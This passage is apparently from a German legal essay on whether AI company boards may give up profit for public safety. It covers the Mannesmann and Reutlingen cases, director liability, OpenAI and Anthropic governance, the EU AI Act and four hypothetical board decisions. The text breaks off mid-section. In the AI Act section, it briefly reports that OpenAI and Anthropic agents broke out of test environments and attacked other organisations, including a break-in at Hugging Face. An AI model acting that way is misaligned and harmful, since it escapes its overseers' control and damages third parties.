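Another passage helps the AI company's board more. Before condemning the bonuses, the judges considered whether shareholders, creditors, employees or the public had any interest in them. They found none, but said that such an interest would have been relevant to whether the committee acted for the good of the enterprise. The judges would have had no reason to check this if only the company's finances mattered. Holding back a dangerous model does serve a public interest, so it differs from the bonuses on a point the judges treated as relevant. But they did not say that a public interest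 alone would have justified a loss.

Deiters rejects the general rule. Whether a trustee may give assets away depends on what the owner wants, and a trustee who receives money for charity has to give it away. In his view, section 76(1) puts the board partly in the position of an entrepreneur who owns the business, so the board may be as generous as a prudent owner would be. The weakness in this argument is that an owner gives away their own money, which is why the Mannesmann judges distinguished the sole trader. The shareholders of an ordinary AG have not entrusted their money to the board for charity.

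### When a breach of duty becomes a crime

Breach of trust carries a fine or up to five years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the accused breached a duty to look after someone else's assets, that this caused a financial loss, and that the accused acted intentionally. A director who was only careless can therefore be liable for damages without having committed this crime.

In the Reutlingen case, the judges added that a gift that breaches company law is criminal only if the breach is serious. The breach is serious if all four signs are present. The judges did not explain what follows if only two or three are present.

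The Düsseldorf court relied on this requirement when it first acquitted the Mannesmann defendants. It thought that the bonuses breached company law, but not seriously, partly because Mannesmann was doing well. The BGH replied that a breach does not also have to be serious to be criminal when it concerns business decisions in general, and that the Reutlingen judges had been concerned only with the special features of gifts. Deiters also rejects the Düsseldorf reasoning, because it would mean that managers of a rich company have to do more damage before they commit a crime.

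Deiters still defends the requirement, provided "serious" means obvious rather than large. The criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann objected that a waiter who pours the host's champagne for his uninvited girlfriend commits a crime, while a director who breaches his duty by paying for an artist friend's party with company money might not. Deiters answers that the waiter had a clear instruction. If the host had allowed waiters to serve their girlfriends a "reasonable" amount, a waiter who poured two whole bottles would have done his job badly, but he would hardly be a criminal. Because directors work under similarly vague rules, Deiters thinks they should face punishment only when the breach is obvious.

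Later case law comes close to this position. In a case about a Bavarian savings bank, the BGH (2021) repeated the four signs and held that, as a rule, management is criminal only if it is indefensible and the error is obvious. The trial court had convicted the bank's chairman over about €256,000 of spending, including luxury trips, a politician's birthday party and work on a hunting association's shooting range, and most of these convictions stood.

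The federal judges acquitted him, however, over two dinners for visiting heads of rural districts, which cost the bank €4,600 and €5,000. The custom dated from 1978, the chairman had no special personal interest in it, and the cost was small for a bank with about €120 million in equity. The dinners also fitted the bank's task of supporting its own district. It did not matter that the bank had not publicised its role. This helps an AI company that cannot publicise its reasons for withholding a model, although a public savings bank is not an AG and the district, which owned the bank, had consented to the payments.

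### How large the sacrifice may be

In 1995 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that a management board must secure the company's survival and its lasting profitability. Fink and Oswald accept the same limit. It gives boards considerable freedom, since a company can be profitable for decades without earning as much as it could. But it does not specify how high the profit has to be or how many bad years a board may accept. For example, a company that earns 1 per cent a year on its capital may survive indefinitely, but few investors would call it profitable.

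Giving up profit can be unlawful even if the company remains lastingly profitable. Defenders of the Mannesmann bonuses had argued that the company's interest strictly forbids a measure only if it endangers survival or profitability, and otherwise only requires directors to weigh everything relevant. The BGH rejected this argument because it would leave little of the duty to look after the company's assets. The bonuses were unlawful even though they did not endanger Mannesmann. A board that preserves lasting profitability therefore still needs a purpose that the law allows it to pursue.

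The amount must also be reasonable for the company's size and financial position. According to the BGH, a board need not stop all giving in a year of losses, just as it may be unwise to slash the advertising budget in a crisis. If earnings stay weak, the board must review its gifts carefully. The company lawyer Hans-Joachim Mertens proposed a similar limit when companies were paying into the fund for former forced labourers. *Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person* reports that he considered such payments lawful unless they lastingly reduced the company's ability to make a profit or arbitrarily exceeded what is customary for a company of that kind and size. Custom gives an AI developer little guidance, because the industry is too young to have settled how much revenue to give up for safety.

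None of these formulas contains a percentage, but American law has been more specific. In 1953 a New Jersey court allowed a company to give $1,500 to Princeton University under a state law that capped total gifts at 5 per cent of capital and surplus unless the shareholders authorised more.

The same law barred gifts to any recipient that owned more than 10 per cent of the voting shares. In 1969 a Delaware court used the limits on tax deductions for gifts to judge whether a gift was reasonable, and *Der Gemeinsinn der juristischen Person* considers tax law a usable yardstick in Germany as well.

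German tax limits show why this yardstick is weak. When Deiters wrote in 2006, a company could generally deduct gifts of up to 5 per cent of its income, or 0.2 per cent of its turnover and wages. The legislature has since raised the limits to 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent to encourage giving, but it hardly meant to let directors give away four times as much of the company's money. Tax law also offers no measure for holding back a product, since a company cannot deduct a profit it never made.

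### Whether the business judgment rule protects unselfish decisions

The business judgment rule protects directors who could reasonably believe that they were acting for the good of the company. Whether a board that expects no advantage for the company can rely on the rule depends on whether "the good of the company" includes the interests of the public or only the company's own advantage.

The Mannesmann judges seem to favour the narrower reading. They cited the rule, then only weeks old, as further support for the principle that directors may not give assets away to no purpose. They also described a protected decision as one directed "exclusively" at the good of the enterprise. But they treated the public's interests as relevant to that good, so "exclusively" need not exclude them. The Reutlingen ruling is more favourable, because it applied the courts' older doctrine of business discretion,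 a forerunner of the statutory rule, to social spending. The uncertainty is one reason Fink and Oswald want a separate social judgment rule.

A board cannot remove the uncertainty by believing in the wider reading. The words "reasonably believe" clearly cover forecasts, such as the chance that a model will cause an accident. They less clearly cover a mistake about the legal meaning of "the good of the company". Courts excuse legal mistakes only under strict conditions. In a 2011 judgment, the Federal Court of Justice required directors who rely on legal advice to have fully informed an independent and qualified adviser and to have checked that the advice was plausible.

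The dispute matters because of the burden of proof. Once the company has shown a loss and conduct that may have been a breach, the directors have to prove due care, or the conditions of the business judgment rule if they rely on it. The rule leaves the burden on them but makes it easier to meet. Under the rule, the AI company's directors would need to show that they had adequate information about the danger and reasonably believed that withholding the model served the company. Without it, they would have to persuade the court that a prudent manager could have given up that much revenue for the sake of strangers. If the court held that the law does not allow this purpose at all, even excellent evidence of the danger would not help them.

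In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, and doubts benefit the accused. The directors could therefore have to pay damages for a decision without being convicted of a crime for it.

Many boards will have mixed motives. Suppose the directors mainly want to protect strangers but also expect avoiding an accident to save the company money. If Deiters is right that a bad motive does not make a defensible decision unlawful, a good motive should not do so either. The directors would keep the rule's protection as long as the commercial reason was sufficient and they honestly believed in it.

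### From gifts to holding back a product

Unlike a gift, a withheld model still belongs to the company. The board can release it later, and in the meantime the company avoids the cost of running it and the liability for any accident. The Mannesmann judges denied the committee any discretion because the bonuses could only harm the company. They contrasted this with a bank's decision to lend, where directors must weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. Withholding a model is usually more like the loan. The Mannesmann prohibition would apply, if at all, only when the board is sure the company will never benefit.

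However, boards can usually pay for gifts out of a small part of their budget, while an AI company that delays its main product may give up most of a year's revenue. If the only test is the size of the sacrifice relative to earnings, as Deiters argues for gifts, a long delay is harder to justify than almost any donation. The test also does not work for a developer that is still making losses, because it has no earnings to compare the sacrifice with. A better test would be whether the company can still pay its staff and creditors and finance its next model.

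Forgone profit is also harder to prove than a gift, which the company can prove with a bank statement. Under section 252 of the Civil Code, the company can claim the profit it could probably have expected in the ordinary course of events. The court may estimate the amount, but for a new kind of model it would have to guess at prices, competitors' products and the cost of accidents. Criminal courts are stricter and treat a lost prospect as a loss only if the profit was already close to certain, so a conviction for withholding an untested product is unlikely.

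Directors should not rely too much on this difficulty in a civil case. To meet the information requirement of the business judgment rule, they need an estimate of the revenue the delay will cost. If the supervisory board later sues them, that estimate will probably be the best evidence of the company's loss.

Deciding when a model is ready for sale is central to an AI company's business, and this mostly favours the board, because remoteness from the business was one of the warning signs in the Reutlingen case. Judges also usually leave decisions about product releases to management. But refusing to sell the main product may stop the business, which a gift does not do. The argument from closeness to the business is therefore stronger for delaying a release or attaching conditions to it than for giving up powerful models altogether, which may also conflict with the business object in the articles.

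The remaining signs concern conduct the board can control. If test results are too dangerous to publish, the management board can still show them to the supervisory board in confidence, since the Reutlingen judges required openness only inside the company. A chief executive who has campaigned for AI safety for years may act on that conviction, but should leave the decision to the whole management board. If the chief executive also runs a charity that would receive money for testing the delayed model, the case begins to resemble that of the minister and his football club.

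## Who can hold directors to account for serving humanity

A chief executive can claim to be delaying a model because it endangers humanity when the actual reason is that it does not work. A board can also ignore a real danger because the model will sell. Somebody should be able to hold the directors to account in both cases, but humanity is not a shareholder and cannot sue them for breaching their duties to the company.

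### The objection that directors would answer to nobody

Critics of the plural view object that a director who serves several interests is accountable for none of them. Adding humanity's interests makes this problem worse, because even if the public knows that a board is using those interests as a pretext, it cannot make the board serve them.

American lawyers debated this in the 1930s. As Teubner recounts, Adolf Berle argued that managers hold their powers in trust and must use them for the shareholders' benefit. Merrick Dodd wanted managers to serve the wider community as well. Berle answered in 1932 that lawyers should not give up the duty to shareholders before they could offer an enforceable duty to someone else.

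The German version is more hostile to management. In *Verwaltung, Konzerngewalt und Rechte der Aktionäre* (1958), a comparison of German and American company law, Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker dismissed the idea of the independent enterprise as an ideology of those in power. On this view, an enterprise has no wishes of its own, so anyone who speaks of its interest is describing what the managers want.

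The Weimar years give the criticism some support. According to Bernd Mertens's chapter in Eisfeld and colleagues, boards with many small shareholders and little supervision tended to follow a company interest that was increasingly separate from the interests of those shareholders. Where one shareholder held a majority, boards followed that shareholder instead.

Scholars of takeover law also warn about directors' power to define the company's interest. In a hostile bid, a buyer makes an offer directly to the shareholders and may replace the directors if it succeeds. Directors who define the company's interest themselves can easily conclude that it requires the bid to fail. The AI company's board members could keep their jobs by saying that the bidder would release dangerous models. The Takeover Act generally forbids the management board to frustrate a bid, but exempts measures that the supervisory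 board has approved.

However, managers can also benefit from the shareholder view. Klages (2007) describes how German banks sold many of their industrial holdings and left supervisory boards, which made managers more dependent on investors who wanted higher returns. Top managers profited greatly from the change, as their pay in the 1990s shows. Mestmäcker's suspicion therefore applies to any doctrine that managers find convenient. According to Gelter (2010), in *Taming or Protecting the Modern Corporation*, continental European theories like the "enterprise in itself" were also meant to protect the business, and through it the stakeholders, from destructive shareholders.

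Supporters of the plural view reply that directors who cite humanity can still be held to account. The directors must explain their decisions to the supervisory board, which can refuse its consent, claim damages or, for grave cause, dismiss them. Whether this answers the objection depends on who would use these powers and in whose interest.

### The supervisory board's duty to sue

A supervisory board can expose a pretext because it can demand reports at any time and inspect the company's books. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil II ZR 78/24* (2025) requires the management board to report on the company's position at least every quarter, even if the company does no business. A supervisory board that receives too little information must take suitable steps to get more. PwC's *Organhaftung* recounts that the chairman in that case had supervised the management board only by asking at chance meetings,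 for instance at the local baker's, whether everything was all right. Accepting the claim that a model is dangerous without asking for the test results would be little better supervision.

The ARAG/Garmenbeck judgment of 1997 limits the supervisory board's freedom to take no action if it finds a pretext. ARAG, an insurer, and its subsidiaries had done business with Garmenbeck Ltd, a letterbox company whose director was an electrician with several criminal convictions. Garmenbeck borrowed at unusually high interest rates, lent at unusually low ones, and could cover its losses only by taking in more money. It collapsed in 1990. Some members of ARAG's supervisory board put the company's loss at more than DM 80 million and wanted to claim damages from the chief executive. The board refused twice, and the dissenting members went to court.

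The Federal Court of Justice set out two steps for such cases:

1. The supervisory board examines whether the company probably has a claim, and whether it could win the case and collect the money. A court can review this assessment almost in full.
2. If the claim is promising, the supervisory board must normally pursue it. Harm to the company's business or reputation can count against a suit. Hardship for the director counts only exceptionally, for instance if the breach and the loss were small but the consequences for the director would be drastic.

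If the AI company's chief executive withheld a model, supposedly for humanity's sake, to help a competitor in which he secretly owned shares, the supervisory board would have to pursue the company's claim against him. It could not drop the claim on the ground that the delay happened to make the world safer. The judges' examples of good reasons for dropping a claim all concern the company itself.

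The case of a sincere board is less clear, because the supervisory board must decide at the first step whether giving up profit for strangers was a breach. If its members approved the delay, they risk liability themselves and have a motive to find no wrongdoing. When a board ignores the good of humanity and the company profits, ARAG/Garmenbeck does not help, because the company has no loss to recover.

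### Shareholders, employees and people with a judgment

Shareholders need not wait for the supervisory board to act. The general meeting can decide by simple majority that the company must claim damages, and can appoint special representatives to pursue the claim. ARAG's shareholders did this while the dispute over the supervisory board's refusal was still before the courts.

Under section 148, shareholders who together hold 1 per cent of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court to let them bring the company's claim in their own names. They must show that they bought their shares before they could have learned of the alleged breach from a publication, and that they asked the company to sue and it did not. The facts must also justify a suspicion that dishonesty or a gross breach of the law or the articles caused the loss.

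This threshold separates the two kinds of director fairly well. The chief executive with shares in a competitor was dishonest, whereas a board that openly gave up profit for safety, relying on a view that several standard commentaries share, has hardly committed a gross breach. But few shareholders will sue even the dishonest director, because they pay the costs if the court refuses to admit the suit. Any damages go to the company, so a holder of 1 per cent of the shares gains only about 1 per cent of the amount recovered.

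The general meeting could also withdraw its confidence from a management board that was reckless with other people's safety, since section 84 does not require the shareholders' reason to be financial. But if the recklessness was profitable, the shareholders would probably prefer to keep the profit, as Bachmann expects.

Employee representatives on the supervisory board may learn early that a model failed its tests. Under ARAG/Garmenbeck, they can, like any other member, ask a court to declare the board's unlawful resolutions void. However, they owe their duty to the company, must keep its secrets, and are elected by colleagues who may want the bonus that a successful release would bring.

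Someone harmed by a model comes closest to enforcing the directors' duties from outside if they win damages that the company cannot pay. In the case of the chairman at the baker's, the management board had gone into property dealing, which the articles did not cover. A buyer of two plots recovered only part of his money from the company. He then attached the company's own claim for damages against the chairman, which let him use that claim to collect what the company still owed him. A pensioner defrauded with the AI company's model could try the same, but would need a claim against the company, an unpaid judgment and a director whose breach had caused the company a loss. This route may compensate individual victims, but it cannot stop a release.

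Each of these people may happen to protect humanity, but none of them represents it. Their powers come from their own stake in the company or from their duty to the company.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

Some American AI companies have given people inside the company the task of looking after humanity. American law gives founders much more freedom than German law to decide who chooses the directors, and it includes company forms that Germany lacks. A German judge cannot use these examples to determine what the company's interest means, but they show what can happen to people given such a task.

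OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose directors chose their own successors. In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, it declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Directors normally owe this duty of loyalty to a company or its shareholders, who can go to court over it. In 2019 OpenAI moved its business into a subsidiary that the charity's directors controlled and outsiders could invest in for a limited return. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a notice advising investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

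On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It apparently acted partly out of concern that he was commercialising products too fast, though Fried and Reiter allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. Microsoft, which owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, heard the news only moments beforehand. When a senior manager protested that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

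About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to reinstate him, and all but one of the directors who had removed him gave up their seats. Investors and employees had no legal authority to hold the board to account and did not represent humanity, but they forced out most of the directors behind the dismissal within a week.

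The supervisory board of an AG would have needed grave cause to dismiss its chief executive. Repeatedly misleading the board could well be enough, but a disagreement about how fast to release products probably would not be. A dismissal takes effect at once and stands unless a court holds it invalid in a final judgment. Shareholders would have elected at least half of the board, so the board would be less likely to surprise the company's largest investor. But the employees of an AG can also threaten to resign, and that threat is serious because a developer of AI models is worth little without them.

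### The public benefit corporation and Musk v. Altman

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to make the charity a large shareholder without control. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, it decided to leave the charity in control. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint every director.

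Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. The statute does not specify how much weight each gets. OpenAI's founding document is stricter on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model.

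This goes further than anything in the Stock Corporation Act, but the people who are supposed to benefit still cannot sue, because Delaware law expressly states that directors owe them no duty. In an unlisted company, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares can bring a claim over how the directors balanced the competing interests. The claim fails if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved.

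The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that they will have the will, means or political influence to do so effectively. But the attorneys general had enough influence in 2025 to keep the Foundation in control, and California's later suit over the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the state is willing to take OpenAI to court. No public authority has comparable power over an ordinary German AG, because the authorities that supervise foundations do not supervise companies, and dissolution under section 396 requires a breach of law.

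Elon Musk, a founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued as a donor to enforce its original mission. He argued that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets to private gain, and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. The judge said that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

A jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

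The case therefore leaves open whether a court would hold OpenAI to its promise, but it shows how much enforcement can depend on finding a suitable plaintiff. The only person who got this far owned a competing AI company and sued too late.

### Anthropic's trust and its off switch

Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, is also a public benefit corporation, but a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of its seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors in consultation with it. Some decisions need the votes of five directors or the consent of a particular director whom investors appoint.

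The investors can end the arrangement. A supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent and so, presumably, remove the trustees. Anthropic has not published the exact size of this majority, but the company's legal advisers, who call the mechanism a failsafe, say it grows over time as the technology becomes more powerful. Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. They think it discourages directors from acting unreasonably, but that investors would hesitate to use it if humanity were visibly in danger, because of public criticism and possible government intervention. That is plausible when everyone can see the danger, but if only the company's own tests reveal it, investors may consider a careful director unreasonable.

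### Guardians who do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter use the term "agents without principals" for people who can put a mission before investors and whom investors did not choose. Most critics expect these agents to give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter add that the agents may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, and its members chose their own successors. In 2021 the board announced that it would end sales through its Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI, too, the board's dismissal of Sam Altman nearly destroyed the investors' stake. He returned, and researchers with a reputation for caution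 eventually left.

Two companies are a small sample, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if its directors had done nothing. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Even so, directors whom nobody can replace may misjudge what their mission requires, and the people harmed by the mistake cannot correct it.

This danger is smaller in an AG. Its directors do not choose their own successors, and every AG already has something like Anthropic's switch, because three quarters of the votes cast can remove the supervisory board members whom the shareholders elected. The new members can decline to reappoint a cautious management board, or dismiss it after a vote of no confidence. The more common worry, that guardians will do too little, fits an AG better, since directors who want another term must please people who mostly want profit. Fried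 and Reiter's point about competition applies to any legal form, since less careful companies may sell a profitable product that a careful one gives up.

In *Musk v. Altman* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), written shortly before the verdict, Teodora Groza draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI. Groza thinks that voluntary commitments give way when commercial pressure builds, and that product rules such as the EU's AI Act come too late because companies make the important choices during research. Groza therefore proposes enforceable safeguards inside AI companies, such as observers appointed by a regulator, compulsory safety boards with independent experts, or golden shares that give public authorities a say.

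OpenAI's history is stronger evidence than Groza suggests that a public authority can make a company keep a commitment. Groza's article describes the attorneys general's conditions as minimal, but the Foundation would have lost control without their intervention. The attorneys general protected the governance structure, but it is too early to know whether the people inside it will stop a dangerous release.

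An AG would be a fairly natural place for such safeguards, because German law already puts people on the supervisory board whom shareholders did not choose. The blog Transformative Private Law argued after Altman's return that OpenAI should have had a stakeholder representing humanity at the table. Founders of an AG could take a small step in that direction by using the articles to entitle a particular shareholder, such as a safety foundation, to fill up to a third of the shareholders' seats on the supervisory board. These members would still have to serve the company's interest, so they could put humanity first only as far as that interest allows.

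Observers and golden shares would need legislation. Germany has a model for observers in banking, where the financial regulator's representatives may attend and speak at supervisory board meetings. Golden shares are harder to introduce. In 2007 the European Court of Justice held that Germany had restricted the free movement of capital, partly by guaranteeing the federal government and Lower Saxony seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board. Public safety can justify such a privilege, but the government would have to show that it needs a share in the company and could not achieve the same aim with a licence requirement.

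## Four decisions at an invented AI company

Suppose a listed AG develops AI models and earns a profit of €200 million a year on a turnover of €1 billion. Its articles give "the development and sale of AI systems" as its business object and do not mention the public, so lawyers would assume that its purpose is profit. The company and all its figures are made up. Its management board is considering four measures:

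1. a grant of €2 million to an outside institute for research on AI safety
2. a six-month delay to a new model, which would cost €60 million
3. permanent withdrawal from a product line that earns half the profit
4. closing the business, because the directors have come to think the technology too dangerous

The legal form is realistic. The translation company DeepL is an SE with its seat in Cologne, so it is subject to largely the same rules as an AG.

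### What the AI Act already requires

The board first has to find out which safety measures the law requires, because the duty of legality leaves it no choice about those. Fink and Oswald make the same distinction, counting only voluntary conduct as serving the common good.

The most important law here is the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in Germany. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, cover models with "systemic risk". The current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. If the invented company's new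 model exceeds it, Article 55 requires the company to:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level"
- record serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

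These duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A reform called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the business federation FEDIL, did not delay them, as the National Law Review notes. It postponed the Act's rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit checks, to December 2027, and its rules for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028.

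The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). For the invented company, the maximum is €30 million, half the cost of the six-month delay. If the Act requires the delay, the board must delay the model even though paying the fine would be cheaper. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

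The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early December, Stanciuc reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

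Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a developer to specify who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each risk. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and its management bodies must oversee this. A company that does not follow the code must show in another adequate way that it complies. Much of the support that a board might present as generosity towards its safety team is therefore a way of complying with the Act.

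The limits of these duties are not always clear. Article 55 requires the company to mitigate risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. It covers risks that arise from a model's development, yet Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, but that a developer might not have to report a future incident. A board that is unsure whether the Act applies to a dangerous test would be wise to assume that it does. The duty to mitigate also may not cover dangers only to people outside Europe, because it is limited to risks "at Union level".

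According to Chambers, German company law has no special rules on how boards oversee AI, so sections 93 and 116 of the Stock Corporation Act apply as usual. *Praxis Impuls KI*, a paper on the website of the German Corporate Governance Code (DCGK), advises that a company's use of AI should meet basic ethical standards, including fairness and social acceptance. The paper deals with AI as a tool for the company's own decisions, so it gives little support to a board that wants to withhold a product.

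### How the results compare

Assume that the company has done everything the AI Act requires and that some danger remains. The four measures then fare as follows, taking the shareholder view in its stricter reading:

| Measure | Shareholder view | Plural view | Duty view | With a safety clause in the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million grant | Lawful if the board can expect at least €2 million in benefits | Lawful | Lawful but not required | Lawful, most clearly for research on the company's own models |
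| Six-month delay | Unlawful on these figures | Lawful if the harm to others is large enough | Board must examine the harm, and on one version may have to delay | Lawful if the harm is serious |
| Withdrawal from half the business | Unlawful unless the line is a very bad risk | Doubtful | Probably not required | Probably lawful if nothing cheaper works |
| Closure | Not for the board to decide | Not for the board to decide | Not for the board to decide | Not for the board to decide |

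No court has ruled on any of these measures at an AI company. The conclusions about the grant rest on a close precedent about gifts, and the conclusions about the closure rest mostly on the wording of the Act. The conclusions about the delay and the withdrawal are inferences from cases about other subjects.

### The grant

The grant is 1 per cent of annual profit. It would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a €400 million accident by half a percentage point, since that would reduce the expected loss by €2 million. The board could also expect it to attract researchers. Nobody can measure such effects precisely, but a supporter of the shareholder view can accept an honest estimate.

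On the plural view, the board does not need this estimate. Lawyers who believe the board has a duty to weigh the common good would expect it to consider the dangers of the company's models, but no version of that duty requires it to donate to a particular institute.

The research grant is well within the courts' limits if the supervisory board knows about it and no director has a stake in the institute. None of the four warning signs from the Reutlingen case is then present. The grant is also proportionally much smaller than the first payment for the football club in Reutlingen, which alone came to between 6 and 8 per cent of an ordinary year's surplus.

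The board's case for the grant depends partly on what the institute studies. If it tests the company's own models, the grant may pay for work that the AI Act requires. If it studies how governments could agree on limits for all developers, the grant serves AI safety as a worldwide cause, and the board has to rely more on the benefit to the company's reputation or on a right to serve the public. A safety clause that mentions only harm from the company's own systems would not make this second grant easier to justify, so founders who want the company to fund wider research should mention that research in the articles.

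### The delay

The delay costs €60 million and averts a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company €400 million. The company's expected saving is therefore €20 million:

0.05 × €400 million = €20 million

€60 million − €20 million = €40 million

Only the risk of harm to others could justify the remaining €40 million. The delay is unlawful on the stricter shareholder view, because Fink and Oswald, following Grigoleit, require it to have a positive expected value for the company. The result would change if the chance of an accident were above 15 per cent, or if the accident would cost the company more than €1.2 billion.

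A supporter of the shareholder view could still defend part of the €40 million. Companies buy insurance even though the premiums exceed the payouts they can expect, because a very large loss can cause harm beyond the money lost. A loss of €400 million would wipe out two years' profit and might lead banks to refuse new loans. But at three times the expected saving, the delay would be an expensive premium. Shareholders who invest in many companies also gain little from such protection, because they can absorb a loss at one of them.

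Liability law partly determines how much of the loss falls on the company rather than on other people. The revised EU Product Liability Directive extends the rules on defective products to AI systems, as Chambers notes. If victims can recover more of their losses from the company, the board can justify more of the delay on commercial grounds.

On the plural view, the board may give up the €40 million to protect strangers. That is a fifth of one year's profit and does not threaten the company's lasting profitability. The board should still ask whether the protection is worth the price. If the accident would also cause €800 million of uncompensated damage, the expected harm to others is €40 million, which equals the amount left to justify. If it would cause only €100 million, the board would be spending €40 million to prevent an expected harm of €5 million, which is hard to call reasonable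 on any view. The comparison is cruder when lives are at risk, but the directors must at least describe the harm they fear in order to make it.

The duty view requires this examination. Under its procedural version, the board may then release the model anyway. Under its outcome-based version, releasing it could be a breach if the harm to others were far larger than the cost of waiting. For example, if the uncompensated damage were €10 billion, the expected harm would be €500 million.

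If the directors breached their duty, the company could try to recover from them the €400 million that the accident would also cost it. On the shareholder view, directors who calculated honestly and released the model would be protected, since the release had an expected gain of €40 million. If the law required them to consider outsiders and they did not, they might lose that protection. They could argue that they would have released the model even if they had considered outsiders, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept this.

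The Reutlingen remark about forgoing profits for ethical reasons supports the delay, and the Mannesmann ruling does not clearly forbid it, since the delay could still save the company €400 million. But neither case involved a measure whose expected benefit is smaller than its cost. The delay is probably lawful, especially if the company can win back some of the lost sales later, but the directors would be taking a legal risk.

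A clause that lets the board withhold a system to prevent serious harm, "even if the company earns less in the long run", would remove most of that risk. The shareholders would then have accepted the €40 million sacrifice in advance, and the dispute would be about whether the harm was serious.

### The withdrawal

Giving up half the profit costs €100 million a year. To justify this commercially, the board would have to expect the product line to cause average losses of €100 million a year, for instance through a 25 per cent annual chance of a €400 million accident. If the line were that dangerous to the company, ordinary care would probably require the board to drop it. If the annual chance of that accident were 5 per cent, the expected saving would be €20 million a year, and the other €80 million would again have to be justified by harm to others.

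The company would still earn €100 million a year, so it would arguably remain profitable in the long term. But the sacrifice must also be reasonable, and a permanent loss of half the profit is hard to defend as reasonable.

The Hamburg ruling on the electricity company HEW also counts against the withdrawal, though the politician in that case was not responding to new test results.

The decision is also harder to defend because it is permanent. Suspending the product line for a year would cost €100 million, protect the public just as well during that year, and let the board resume sales if researchers find a remedy. A board that gives up the line for good has to explain why it ruled out a suspension. Selling the line to a competitor would bring in money but leave strangers exposed to the same danger.

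The duty view adds little, because most supporters of a stronger duty would want the legislature to decide whether a whole class of products should disappear.

The business object does not prevent the withdrawal, since the company would go on developing and selling other AI systems. A more specific object could cause trouble. Implisense's *DeepL SE* quotes the commercial register, which describes DeepL's object as developing and providing internet services, "in particular" in connection with computer translation. The board of a company with such an object could give up translation and still run internet services, but shareholders might argue that it had abandoned the core of the business.

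The board probably does not need the shareholders' consent. In Holzmüller (1982), the Federal Court of Justice required a board to consult the general meeting before it moved about 80 per cent of the company's assets into a subsidiary. Half the profit is well below that level, and a withdrawal is a different kind of measure from a transfer to a subsidiary. The directors would still be wise to ask, because a lawful resolution relieves them of liability. Section 119(2) allows the management board to submit a management question to the general meeting, which normally decides by simple majority.

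A safety clause ranked equally with profit would probably let the board withdraw from the line on its own authority if the line threatened serious harm and cheaper precautions had failed. The board would still have to pursue profit with the rest of the business.

### The closure

The management board may not close a lawful and profitable business because it considers the technology too dangerous, whichever reading of the company's interest applies. Closure would destroy the shareholders' investment, contrary to the shareholder view, and even the plural view requires the company to remain profitable in the long term. A duty to weigh the public's interests does not give the board powers that belong to the shareholders. Closure would also breach the articles, because the company would no longer develop or sell AI systems.

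The decision belongs to the general meeting, which has several options:

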